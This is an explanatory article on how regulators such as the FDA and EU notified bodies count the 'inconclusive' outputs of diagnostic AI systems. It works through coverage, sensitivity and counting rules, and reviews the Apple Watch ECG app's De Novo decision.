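# How regulators evaluate AI systems that decline to answer some cases

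## Why a system that can decline is hard to grade

Some AI systems do not answer every case. Software that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease labels some patients positive and others negative, and returns a message such as "insufficient quality" for the rest. Other products print "Inconclusive" or "No Result". Each of these is a no-answer output, a result that means the system has declined to decide the case. Engineers build this option in deliberately. An ordinary machine learning model makes a prediction for any input, including those it will probably get wrong. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) argues against that behavior in many applications where mistakes have severe consequences. Researchers have studied models that can decline to answer since 1970.

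The cases a system leaves unanswered are mostly the hard ones, so its accuracy on the rest goes up even if the software hasn't improved. A regulator deciding whether hospitals may buy the product, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, has to choose how to count the people who got no answer.

### Reasons for declining

The simplest reason for a system to decline is that it cannot read the input, for example because a photograph is blurred or half of a heart trace is missing. A separate quality check often stops such a case before the main model produces a score, and retaking the photograph or recording more carefully may fix the problem.

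A case can be readable but still outside the system's scope, such as a child's scan when the developers trained the software only on adults. Researchers call declining such a case novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines this as rejecting a case from a region with little or no training data.

Other cases are readable and in scope but too close to call, and declining those is called ambiguity rejection. Suppose the software computes a score between 0 and 1 and has cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7. It reports "positive" above 0.7, "negative" below 0.3, and gives no answer in between. *Classification with Reject Option* expresses the same rule with a single threshold *t*, accepting a prediction only if the model gives its most likely label a probability above *t*. With two labels and *t* = 0.7, the model declines when the score lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Raising *t* to 0.9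 widens that range to 0.1 to 0.9, so the model declines more cases.

A regulator has reason to care why a system declined a case. The manufacturer chooses the cut-offs, and so largely controls how many close calls go unanswered. Unreadable inputs depend much more on the clinic's cameras and staff. The device's scope determines whether a case counts at all. If the label restricts the device to adults, a child is not an eligible case, but an adult with an unusual eye is. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) puts nearly all of these cases into one category, "ambiguous", which it defines as any result other than positive or negative. Its list includes "inconclusive", "uninterpretable" and "unavailable" results.

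A policy refusal looks like an abstention due to uncertainty but has a different cause. A chatbot that will not explain how to culture anthrax may well be able to answer correctly, but its developer has decided that it should not. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, distinguishes three considerations: whether the query can be answered, how confident the model is, and whether the query and response fit human values. A refusal based on values gives a grader no information about accuracy, so a raw count of a chatbot's unanswered questions mixes these refusals with abstentions that have other causes. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests how language models handle unanswerable questions by looking for expressions of ignorance or uncertainty and for responses that point out a problem in the question.

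Different causes of abstention can overlap inside a model. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a direction in a model's internal activity for each of three causes: an ambiguous query, missing knowledge and conflict with human values. Shifting the activity along one direction also changed how the model abstained for the other causes. A developer who tunes a model to refuse dangerous requests might therefore also change how often it answers "I don't know", though steering a model in an experiment differs from training it.

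### The measures

Grading needs a reference standard, the best available method of establishing the truth about a case. For breast cancer it might be the pathologist's finding from a biopsy. Given the truth, one can compute three simple shares. Coverage is the share of all eligible cases on which the system gives an answer. Answered-case accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. All-case accuracy takes the same right answers and divides them by all eligible cases, answered or not. It follows that

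all-case accuracy = coverage × answered-case accuracy.

Medicine splits accuracy into two measures, because missing a disease and raising a false alarm are different errors. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. In the FDA guidance's example, 220 people take a test and 51 of them have the condition. The test is positive for 44 of the 51, a sensitivity of 86.3%, and negative for 168 of the other 169, a specificity of 99.4%.

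A patient with a test result usually wants to know how far to trust it. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right (here 44 of 45, or 98%), and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are right (168 of 175, or 96%). Both depend on how common the condition is. If 10,000 people take the same test and only 51 have the condition, it will produce about 59 false positives along with the 44 true positives. The positive predictive value then drops to about 43%, even though the test hasn't changed.

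None of these formulas has a place for a third output. The FDA guidance says that if a test's instructions allow any result besides positive or negative, the standard measures "do not directly apply", and discarding the extra results will probably bias the estimates. It separately warns that eliminating difficult cases, by recruiting only the very healthy and the very sick, gives "an overly optimistic picture" of a device. A device's cut-off for declining cases can have the same effect, even when the investigators recruited everyone they should have.

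A medical reference standard sorts people into two groups, condition present or condition absent, so a no-answer output can never match it. In other fields, declining can be the right response to a case. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on a clinical-audit task in which the agent reads a patient's record and chooses among four verdicts. Two are a plain yes and a plain no. The other two are kinds of "indeterminate", one for a record that lacks the necessary data and one for a case that is ambiguous on medical grounds. The evaluators check for appropriate abstention as well as correctness.

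### One hundred cases

In a hypothetical screening program, 20 of 100 eligible people have the disease. The software classifies everyone and ranks the results by confidence. The 50 highest-confidence results include one error, the next 25 include three, the next 15 include four, and the last 10 include four. The manufacturer can raise the confidence cut-off so that the software withholds the lowest-confidence results.

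| Cases answered | Right | Wrong | Answered-case accuracy | All-case accuracy | Sensitivity on answered cases | Sick people found, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 | 12 | 88% | 88% | 75% (15 of 20) | 15 |
| 90 | 82 | 8 | 91% | 82% | 81% (13 of 16) | 13 |
| 75 | 71 | 4 | 95% | 71% | 91% (10 of 11) | 10 |
| 50 | 49 | 1 | 98% | 49% | 100% (6 of 6) | 6 |

Changing only the cut-off raises answered-case accuracy from 88% to 98%, but reduces the number of right answers from 88 to 49. The contrast is even greater for sensitivity. At the tightest setting, the manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the software detected every sick person it gave an answer to, even though it found only six of the twenty sick people.

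The improvement is real because eleven fewer people get a wrong result, which may matter a great deal if a wrong result leads to surgery or false reassurance. But 39 people who would have had a right answer now get none.

Withholding answers can never increase the number of correct ones, but it can raise accuracy on the answered cases if errors tend to have lower confidence scores than correct answers. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, withholding 50 verdicts would leave accuracy at around 88% and the number of correct answers at around 44. Researchers often measure how much accuracy a system gains by declining cases with an error-reject curve, which plots the error rate against the share of cases declined.

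Systems with nearly the same overall accuracy can need different amounts of human review. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agent systems on 750 audit cases. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. For the combination of human and machine to qualify at 76% reliability, a human would have to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. A buyer could not have seen this difference from accuracy scores at full coverage, where each system answers every case.

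### How a device reaches the market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A new type of device falls into class III, the highest-risk class, by default. Class III devices need premarket approval (FDA, *Regulatory Controls*), which requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness, but two less demanding routes matter more here.

De Novo is the route for a new type of low-to-moderate-risk device with nothing comparable already on the market. If the FDA grants the request, it writes a classification for the new type and, for class II devices, attaches binding requirements called special controls. These can include performance standards, labeling rules or data that the manufacturer must supply before sale. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency publishes a summary of the evidence behind each decision to grant, which it began doing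 voluntarily in 2010.

The next company with a similar product can use the 510(k) route, which requires it to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, the predicate. Under FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the two devices must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and leave the new device as safe and effective as the predicate. *De Novo Pre Submission Meetings* (2023), a guide for device developers from the US National Institutes of Health, notes that the special controls from a De Novo grant will probably set the standard for similar devices later. If reviewers let the first product of its kind set its unanswered cases aside, companies with later products can cite that decision as a precedent.

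Studies for either route may have a performance goal, a minimum result, set before the study begins, that the device must reach. FDA guidance from 2013 on clinical study design generally recommends against a goal that comes from the manufacturer or one that the agency devises alone for a single submission. Under the guidance, reaching or missing the goal does not by itself determine whether reviewers accept the results.

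A goal of 90% sensitivity means little until someone specifies which cases belong in the denominator. The invented screening program would miss that goal if it answered everyone, with a sensitivity of 75%, but would meet it if it answered only 75 people, because it would detect 10 of the 11 sick people among them (91%). This comparison ignores statistical uncertainty, which would be very large with only eleven sick people.

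In Europe, by contrast, a government agency does not assess most medical devices above the lowest risk class. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which has four risk classes, gives that job to notified bodies, independent organizations that national authorities vet and designate. Their trade association, Team-NB (2025), lists the devices that need a notified body as everything in classes IIa, IIb and III, plus sterile and measuring devices in class I. Once the assessment is complete, the manufacturer may affix the CE marking and sell the device. The European Commission (2012), describing the older directives, called this a conformity assessment as opposed to pre-market authorization by a regulator. The current regulation kept this arrangement but requires stronger clinical evidence.

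The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the rules and again keep the notified bodies, which numbered 51 under the Medical Devices Regulation by the Commission's count. The text was still open to change in autumn 2026. Because the judgments are spread over so many organizations, finding a European position on unanswered cases is harder than reading through the FDA's published decisions.

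### What should earn credit

Regulators in the US and Europe must decide whether a device should get credit for answering more cases, for being right when it answers, or for both. Machine learning researchers face a similar choice. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes two options for a designer, who can fix the coverage (the share of cases the system answers) and minimize the error, or fix a tolerable error and maximize the coverage.

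In the hundred cases, a rule that requires 90% coverage yields 82 right answers and eight wrong ones. A rule that allows errors in at most 6% of answers selects the one of the four settings that gives 75 answers, four of them wrong. Either rule is defensible, but fixing one quantity and ignoring the other works badly. A regulator who looks only at accuracy on answered cases will prefer the version that gives half the patients no answer, and one who looks only at coverage will push the software to answer the last ten cases, of which it gets six right.

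All-case accuracy combines both quantities in a single figure, but it is biased toward answering. It counts a wrong answer and a missing answer the same way, so answering one more case can never lower the score, and a lucky guess raises it. The setting in the table that answers every patient therefore always scores best. Whether that setting is also best for patients depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

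## Ways to count the unanswered cases

All-case accuracy counts a missing answer as wrong, but there are other ways to count it. The choice can change a device's sensitivity by twenty percentage points without any change to the software. The options are easiest to compare in a table with a separate row for unanswered cases.

### The three-by-two table

The usual table for a diagnostic test has four cells, with rows for positive and negative results and columns for whether the condition is present or absent. Adding a row for unanswered cases makes six cells. Suppose a program screens 1,000 eligible people, 200 of whom have the condition, and the software returns these invented results.

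| Result | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 144 | 36 | 180 |
| No answer | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Negative | 16 | 684 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The software answers 88% of cases overall, but it gives no answer for 20% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. Its measured performance therefore depends on how the evaluator counts the unanswered cases.

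| Treatment of unanswered cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90.0% (144/160) | 95.0% (684/720) | 80.0% (144/180) | 97.7% (684/700) |
| Count them as positive | 92.0% (184/200) | 85.5% (684/800) | 61.3% (184/300) | 97.7% (684/700) |
| Count them as negative | 72.0% (144/200) | 95.5% (764/800) | 80.0% (144/180) | 93.2% (764/820) |
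| Count them all as errors | 72.0% (144/200) | 85.5% (684/800) | 55.4% (144/260) | 92.4% (684/740) |

Counting unanswered cases as positive gives a higher sensitivity than leaving them out, because 40 sick people the software never flagged count as detected. It also lowers specificity, because 80 healthy people count as false alarms. Counting unanswered cases as negative has the opposite effect. A manufacturer who could choose the counting rule after seeing the data might quote 92% sensitivity under one rule and 95.5% specificity under another.

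A clinic could treat every unanswered patient as positive by referring them all to a specialist, or as negative by sending them all home. The last row of the table counts them all as errors, which penalizes the software for not answering. A clinic could not follow that row as a policy, because staff would have to know who is sick to misclassify every unanswered patient on purpose.

### Coverage limits sensitivity

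The 72% in the table can be worked out from two other numbers. Write TP for the sick people who test positive, FN for those who test negative and U for those who get no answer. Then

all-case sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN + U)

= TP / (TP + FN) × (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + U).

The first fraction is sensitivity on the answered cases, and the second is the share of sick people who got an answer. So

all-case sensitivity = answered-case sensitivity × coverage among people with the condition.

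Here that is 90% × 80% = 72%. The same steps for healthy people give an all-case specificity of 95% × 90% = 85.5%.

The formula must use coverage among people with the condition. Multiplying the 90% sensitivity by the overall coverage of 88% would give 79%, which is about seven points too high. Readers therefore can't work out how many sick people the software finds if the manufacturer publishes only sensitivity and overall coverage.

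All-case sensitivity cannot exceed coverage among sick people. If software declines to answer a fifth of their cases, it will miss at least a fifth of them, however accurate its answers are. If a regulator wanted this program to find 85% of sick people, and sensitivity on the answered cases stayed at 90%, the program would have to answer 94.4% of sick people's cases.

A buyer might also ask how sensitive the software would be if it had to answer everyone. The table can't settle that, but it does set limits. At worst the software would get every unanswered sick person wrong, and at best it would get every one right. With *S* for answered-case sensitivity and *c* for coverage among the sick, the limits are

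*S* × *c* and *S* × *c* + (1 − *c*),

or 72% and 92% in the example. The corresponding limits for specificity are 85.5% and 95.5%. They hold whatever the reason for declining, though they ignore the sampling error that any real study has. The gap between them is simply the share of people left unanswered. At 98% coverage it shrinks to two points, and the choice of treatment hardly matters.

### Intention to diagnose

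Medical researchers were debating how to count unclear test results long before anyone sold diagnostic AI. Simel, Feussner and colleagues (1987), in *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, complained that conventional analysis led investigators either to exclude patients without a clear result or to put them in the wrong cells of the four-cell table. They proposed routinely using a six-cell table, with a middle row for unclear results, and redefined sensitivity and specificity to match. They also proposed reporting the "test yield", which corresponds to coverage.

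One classification divides unclear test results into three kinds, partly by likelihood ratio, which compares how often a result occurs in sick people with how often it occurs in healthy ones. An uninterpretable result comes from a test that did not meet minimum standards. An intermediate result has a likelihood ratio between those of a negative and a positive result, so it carries some information. An indeterminate result has a ratio of about 1, so it leaves the probability of disease about the same.

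In the invented program, the ratio for no answer is 20% divided by 10%, or 2. One third of the people who get no answer are sick, compared with one fifth of everyone screened. An evaluator who drops the middle row hides this difference from doctors, who could use it to decide whom to examine first.

The strictest method, called "intention to diagnose", counts every unanswered case as an error. The name echoes intention-to-treat analysis in drug trials, which keeps patients in their original group even if they never take the drug. Schütz tested the method on studies of coronary CT angiography in a Berlin medical thesis, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (2013), based on a 2012 article with Peter Schlattmann and Marc Dewey. Coronary CT angiography is a scan of the heart's arteries that doctors can use instead of threading a catheter into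 them, but calcium in the artery walls can make parts of the scan unreadable.

The search found 120 eligible studies with 10,287 patients, which handled unreadable scans very differently. Only 26 of them, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail for both a four-cell and a six-cell table. In those 26, pooled sensitivity was 98.2% with the four-cell table and 92.7% when unreadable scans counted as errors, and the positive likelihood ratio fell from 9.1 to 4.4. Schütz concluded that the lower figures more realistically reflect the test's performance in the clinic.

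Other researchers have adopted the rule. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, a later meta-analysis of the same kind of scan, used it as a worst-case scenario. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to sources of bias, recommends it as the conservative choice and warns that excluding unclear results can leave a study with an unrepresentative set of extreme cases.

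### When leaving cases out does no harm

Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) disagreed in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*. They treated an unreadable scan as missing data and asked why it was missing. If someone accidentally contaminates a urine sample, for example, the accident is unrelated to what the test would have shown, so the remaining samples give a fair estimate of sensitivity and specificity.

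Leaving out the unanswered cases does not bias sensitivity if their results are what statisticians call "missing at random," a weaker condition than missing purely by accident. The chance of a missing result may depend on things the investigators know, such as whether the patient has the disease, but not on the result the test would have given. Even if sick people go unanswered more often than healthy ones, the sick people without an answer would have tested positive as often as those with one.

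Leaving out the unanswered cases can still distort the predictive values, because it changes the mix of sick and healthy people. In the invented program, 20% of the people screened are sick, but only 18% of those who get an answer are. If the software could answer all 1,000 people with the same 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, its positive predictive value would be 81.8%, not 80%. The 80% is correct for a patient who gets a positive result from the current software, but not for a version that answers everyone.

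Ma and colleagues tested the argument on simulated data with a true sensitivity of 70% and a true specificity of 90%, using 5,000 meta-analyses for each scenario. When a tenth of results were missing at random in both groups, leaving them out gave almost exactly the right sensitivity and specificity. Counting them as errors underestimated sensitivity by 12.6% and specificity by 11.9%, in relative terms. They also reanalyzed the 26 heart-scan studies. Estimated sensitivity fell from 98.0% when cases were left out to 91.7% when they were counted as errors, and specificity fell from 87.4% to 76.2%.

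The simulations assume that results are missing at random, so they cannot show whether that was true of the heart scans. The drop in the thesis doesn't prove that the higher figures were biased either, since counting extra errors can only lower a score. The two sides are largely estimating different things. Ma and colleagues want to know how well the test distinguishes sick people from healthy ones, apart from its failures to produce a result. An engineer comparing two algorithms may well want that number. Intention to diagnose measures how often a patient who goes for the test gets the right answer, which is what a hospital needs to know when choosing a screening program.

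The defense of leaving cases out fails, though, for software that declines close calls. The software declines because of the same score that would have determined its answer, and the assumption rules out that dependence. In the earlier example of one hundred people, the software had a sensitivity of 75% when it answered everyone and 91% when it withheld the 25 least confident results. Nobody could calculate the 75% from the answered cases alone.

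Unreadable inputs are harder to judge because some of their causes are related to the patient's disease. A smudged lens probably has little to do with it, but *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) cites research on ultrasound of the aortic valve in which heavy calcium deposits were associated with uninterpretable images. If severe disease spoils the image, leaving those patients out could even make a test look worse than it is, because severe cases are often easier to detect. Ma and colleagues accept that once the assumption fails, the size and direction of the bias are hard to predict.

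Repeating the test can resolve some unanswered cases. If staff retake a blurred photograph and the second attempt succeeds, the evaluator can ignore the first, provided that clinics will also retake photographs. Repeating the test is less useful when the system declined because the score was too close to the cutoff, since the same patient should get a similar score again, apart from random variation.

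### Following the patient

Shinkins and colleagues instead propose choosing the way of counting unanswered cases that matches how clinicians will use the results. Their example is CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, in patients who might have bladder cancer. Of 148 patients with cancer, the scan was positive in 130, inconclusive in 10 and negative in 8. Of 599 without cancer, it was positive in 1, inconclusive in 101 and negative in 497.

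Leaving out the 111 inconclusive scans gives a sensitivity of 94%, a specificity of nearly 100% and a positive predictive value of 99%. But missing a cancer is so serious that every patient with an inconclusive scan would still need a rigid cystoscopy, an examination of the bladder with a metal tube, just as they would after a positive scan. Counting inconclusive scans as positive barely changes sensitivity, at 95%, but lowers specificity to 83% and the positive predictive value to 58%, which means that more than four in ten patients sent for the examination would not have cancer.

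Almost all the inconclusive scans came from people without cancer, so they mainly lowered specificity. The scan gave a clear result to 93% of patients with cancer and 83% of those without. A regulator who set a pass mark for sensitivity alone would have missed this problem. Inconclusive results were informative here too. Of the patients who received one, 9% had cancer, compared with 20% of all patients and under 2% of those with a negative scan, which makes it an intermediate result in the 1987 terminology.

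The researchers also considered excluding the inconclusive scans and adding a figure to warn the reader. Test yield (coverage) was 85%. The scan classified 84% of all patients correctly, a measure the researchers call "effectiveness" and which is the same as all-case accuracy. With the inconclusive scans excluded, the figure was 99%. The researchers worried that readers would skip the unfamiliar number and remember the sensitivity. Meta-analysts usually pool only sensitivity and specificity, so their reviews tend to omit a separate coverage figure.

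In 1987, Simel and colleagues proposed putting unreadable results in the same row as other unclear ones. Shinkins and colleagues instead reserve the middle row for *valid* inconclusive results, where the test worked but the answer fell between positive and negative. They would report *invalid* results, such as a contaminated sample or a missing reading, outside the table, along with their causes.

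The distinction between inconclusive and invalid results makes sense for a laboratory test, but it lets an AI developer influence which cases are counted, because the developer writes both the quality check and the main model. A stricter quality check would turn some difficult images from inconclusive results into invalid ones and remove them from the table, but the total number of people without an answer would not fall. For such products it seems safer to require developers to report both groups, each broken down by true condition.

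### What researchers disclose

Each of these calculations needs all six numbers, but published studies often leave some out. Shinkins and colleagues gathered 22 systematic reviews that had checked 1,156 diagnostic studies against a reporting checklist. Of those studies, 400 (35%) explicitly reported their unclear and missing results. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, perhaps partly because reviewers interpreted the requirement differently.

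STARD, the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy, is a checklist first published in 2003. Under item 15 of the 2015 version, authors should report "how indeterminate index test or reference standard results were handled". The index test is the one under evaluation. The item also covers the reference standard because a biopsy, for example, can fail to give a clear answer. The table then needs a third column.

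Item 15 does not prescribe how to count indeterminate results. EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, the explanation that accompanies it, lists several options: ignore them, report them but leave them out of the accuracy figures, give them their own category, or reclassify them. Reclassifying them all as errors is the "worst-case scenario", and reclassifying them all as correct is the "best-case scenario". Together, these produce the limits calculated above. As an example, the explanation quotes a study of appendicitis in children that used the worst case. It also encourages authors always to report how often indeterminate results occurred and why, and notes that some studies have put the frequency as high as 40%.

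The update did not fix the problem, at least in one journal. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 diagnostic studies that *European Radiology* published in 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% reported the information in item 15. Some of the others may have had no unclear results, but readers cannot tell which. Fewer than 20% gave a cross-tabulation of test results against the reference standard, so for most studies readers could not rebuild even the four-cell table.

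In September 2025, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published a version of the STARD checklist for AI, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the plan for it, argued that much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had appeared without AI-specific reporting guidance, which made studies hard to appraise and compare. Like STARD, it is a guideline for writing up studies and does not prescribe how to conduct them. A manufacturer could comply with it in full while leaving every unanswered case out of its headline figures.

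### The FDA's 2007 guidance

The FDA was stricter in its 2007 statistical guidance. It warned about bias under the heading "Avoid elimination of equivocal results", and called discarding them "inappropriate" in its summary of bad practices. The heading is in a list about comparing a new test with something less reliable than a reference standard. But the summary covers measures of "diagnostic accuracy or agreement", so it also applies to studies with a reference standard.

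As an alternative, the agency suggests reporting performance twice, once with the equivocal results counted as positive and once with them counted as negative. For the invented program, the first method gives a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 85.5%, and the second gives 72% and 95.5%. The lower sensitivity (72%) and the lower specificity (85.5%) together form the intention-to-diagnose result, so readers can find the worst case even though the agency does not ask for it by name.

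The FDA presents this as "one option" and adds that it "may or may not be reasonable for your situation". It advises manufacturers to consult its statisticians. It does not say which set of figures to judge a device on, or whether both should reach the performance goal. With the invented numbers and a sensitivity goal of 85%, the software would pass under one count and fail under the other.

A separate recommendation is that manufacturers report the number of ambiguous results, broken down by what the reference standard showed, and account for everyone they planned to test, tested, analyzed and omitted. Ambiguous results include equivocal, incomplete and unavailable ones. A result is equivocal if the test, used according to its instructions, classifies it as something other than positive or negative. A printed "Inconclusive" would be both equivocal and ambiguous, but a result lost when a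 computer crashed would only be ambiguous. The warning against discarding results applies to equivocal results, while the recommended count includes all ambiguous ones.

The agency also recommends giving percentages together with the fractions behind them. If a study with 200 sick participants reports "90% (144/160)", readers can see that 40 of those participants were left out of the calculation, which they couldn't tell from the percentage alone.

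The FDA guidance has no standard formula for software with a built-in no-answer output, because its measures do not directly fit a test with a third outcome. It provides a warning, one suggested method and a referral to the agency's statisticians. The guidance also does not bind manufacturers or the agency. In FDA guidance, "should" means recommended, not required, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. Reviewers later accepted figures based only on answered cases for Apple's ECG app and for Canvas Dx, an aid to diagnosing autism. The guidance's stated scope is 510(k) and premarket approval applications, with no mention of De Novo requests, the route for new types of device.

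### No calls in genetic tests

The FDA does recommend leaving out unanswered cases for one kind of test. Its *Considerations for Design, Development, and Analytical Validation of Next Generation Sequencing (NGS)* (2018), which FDA records still list as final guidance, covers tests that read a patient's DNA to help diagnose inherited diseases. These tests make a "no call" when the data at a position are too poor to identify the DNA letter there. The guidance uses a three-by-two table much like the one above, with no calls and invalid calls in the bottom row.

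The three accuracy measures are positive percent agreement, negative percent agreement and a version of positive predictive value. The first two use the same arithmetic as sensitivity and specificity but compare the test with another method. The manufacturer should leave no-calls out of all three measures and report them separately as a share of all samples, of samples positive by the comparison method, and of samples negative by that method. For the invented program, those figures would be 12%, 20% and 10%.

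The breakdown makes this kind of exclusion much less misleading than the usual one. A reader who sees 90% agreement on positive samples and a 20% no-call rate among them can multiply 90% by 80% to get the all-case figure of 72%. Publishing only the 12% would not allow that. But the reader still has to do the multiplication, and most people will remember the 90%.

The FDA reconciles this with its general advice by distinguishing a no call from an equivocal result. It says an equivocal result passes the quality checks but is neither positive nor negative, whereas a no call often means there were too few good data to decide. Shinkins and colleagues draw a similar distinction between valid and invalid results. The FDA's distinction fits less well with the 2007 definition of "equivocal", which covers any result other than positive or negative that a test reports when used as instructed. A manufacturer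 whose software prints "insufficient quality" could cite the 2018 text to justify leaving those cases out, and a critic could cite the 2007 text to object.

Sequencing laboratories also have remedies that a screening clinic may lack. The FDA asks developers to define what happens after a failed run, such as running the sample again, filling in the regions that failed or confirming the result with an older sequencing method. It also asks them to state the probability of failure and the follow-up steps in the labeling. A gap at one position can leave the rest of a patient's report intact, while a patient whose retinal photograph gets no answer has no result.

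The agency does not set a general limit on no-calls. The acceptable number depends on the test's design and purpose, and it may have to be minimal when doctors need results quickly.

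## Pass marks set on answered cases alone

In at least two De Novo decisions, the FDA accepted performance goals that covered only the people who got an answer. The 2018 decision concerned the Apple Watch's ECG app, which failed to classify about one in eight recordings. The 2021 decision concerned Canvas Dx, an aid to diagnosing autism that gave no answer for two in three children. The FDA's published results tables for both devices include the unanswered cases, so readers can recalculate performance under other rules for counting them.

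### The Apple ECG app

The app looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. The wearer holds a finger on the watch's crown for 30 seconds, and the app displays "Atrial Fibrillation", "Sinus Rhythm" (the normal rhythm) or "Inconclusive". Consumers can use it without a prescription, for information only. *Apple Sets the Stage for FDA Regulation* (Mulero, 2018) reports that the FDA granted Apple's request on September 11, 2018, along with one for a second Apple Watch app. FDAnews' *FDA Highlights Mobile App Innovation, Cites De Novo Reviews* reports that two of the agency's leaders said it had worked closely with Apple throughout development and testing. The study's counting rule therefore probably didn't surprise the reviewers.

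"Inconclusive" can mean two things. According to the FDA's decision summary, hosted by the consulting firm Innolitics, the algorithm labels a noisy recording "unreadable" and a clear one "unclassified" if the rhythm doesn't fit its categories. Those categories exclude heart rates below 50 or above 120 beats per minute, so someone in atrial fibrillation with a heart rate of 130 would get "Inconclusive" even from a perfect recording. Apple chose that limit and could change it. According to Innolitics, a later version classifies a wider range of heart rates. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists that version as cleared in October 2020.

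Apple's study enrolled 602 people at five sites. About half were in atrial fibrillation at enrollment, and the rest had no known diagnosis of it. Staff coached each person on posture and grip, let them rest for five minutes, and then took simultaneous recordings with a prototype watch and a 12-lead ECG, the standard hospital method. Three cardiologists classified the recordings independently and settled disagreements by majority. Their reading of the 12-lead ECG was the reference standard.

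The goals were 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity. The protocol limited the calculation to pairs of recordings that were readable and classifiable.

| App's result | Atrial fibrillation | Sinus rhythm | Other rhythm | Reference unreadable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 236 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 241 |
| Sinus rhythm | 4 | 238 | 4 | 1 | 247 |
| Unreadable | 30 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 49 |
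| Unclassified | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| No result reported | 13 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 46 |
| Total | 290 | 295 | 14 | 3 | 602 |

Among the people it classified, the app was right about 236 of the 240 with atrial fibrillation, a sensitivity of 98.3%, and 238 of the 239 in sinus rhythm, a specificity of 99.6%. The lower confidence limits, 95.8% and 97.7%, were also above the goals, so the app passed.

Of the 556 people with a reported result, 68 (12.2%) had results that were unreadable or unclassified. The FDA's summary also gives figures that include these people, with the app identifying 236 of 277 people with atrial fibrillation (85.2% sensitivity) and 238 of 263 people in sinus rhythm (90.5% specificity). Both figures are below the goals, though the goals did not apply to this count. The shortfall in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance, since the upper confidence limit of 89.2% is also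 below the goal, but the confidence interval for specificity extends above its goal to 93.8%, so that shortfall could be.

Most of the difference comes from coverage. The app classified 86.6% of people with atrial fibrillation and 90.9% of those in sinus rhythm. If its sensitivity on answered cases stayed the same, it would have had to classify 91.5% of people with atrial fibrillation to detect 90% of them.

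A 90% goal on all cases might have been hard for any algorithm to meet with these recordings. In an additional analysis, cardiologists read the watch's traces. They never mistook one rhythm for the other, but they could not read 35 of the 531 traces, and 24 of those came from people with atrial fibrillation. If unreadable traces count as misses, the cardiologists identified 243 of the 267 people with the condition, or 91%. A 90% goal would therefore have left almost no room for error even with expert readers. The cardiologists gave no answer for 9% of the people with the condition, compared with 13% for the app, so perhaps two thirds of the app's unanswered cases in this group were due to the quality of the traces.

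Both sensitivity figures, including the 85.2%, leave out atrial fibrillation faster than 120 beats per minute, because the cardiologists classified it as "other rhythm". Only 14 people were in that category, so the effect on this study is small. The participants had all just rested, but people at home may use the app because their heart is racing, so the effect could be larger there.

Apple also tested the algorithm on archived recordings, using another scoring rule. If a recording showed no atrial fibrillation, Apple scored "inconclusive" as a true negative, so declining to classify the recording counted as a correct answer.

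### The 46 people with no reported result

Both pairs of percentages omit the 46 people in the table's "no result reported" row. Leaving out 14 of them seems fair. They did not belong in the study, because they had a history of intermittent atrial fibrillation but had joined the group that was supposed to have none.

Technical faults account for the other 32. The study needed two recordings of the same heartbeats, and in some cases the investigators could not synchronize or align them, or the reference recording was inverted. A customer at home has no second recording, so these faults are not evidence about the app's performance. Among the remaining faults, three of the watch's own recordings were inverted and one was too short. The largest group, 12 people, was labeled "Fast Settle Switch Not Detected", which the FDA's summary does not explain. Some of these might have been failed readings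 for an ordinary user, or quirks of the prototype.

Counting all 13 people with atrial fibrillation in this row as missed would lower the sensitivity by almost four points, to 81.4% (236 of 290). That is too harsh, because many of the faults were in the experiment. But how to count them depends on someone's judgment about whether the study or the product caused a missing result.

### Why the FDA authorized the app

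The FDA saw the main benefit as convenience. A person can make a recording while they have symptoms, which is especially useful if the symptoms are too brief and infrequent for ordinary monitors to catch. A doctor can look at the recording later. The agency also said finding atrial fibrillation early lets high-risk patients start anticoagulants, which can reduce their risk of stroke.

It attributed nearly all of the probable risks to false results or users' mistakes. It gave a false-negative rate of 1.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.4% for recordings the app classified. It acknowledged that about one reading in eight was inconclusive, but did not say how much that reduced the benefit. Some benefit remains because the app saves inconclusive recordings too. Users can also try again, which might help when a recording is unreadable, as 49 of the 68 unanswered recordings in the study were.

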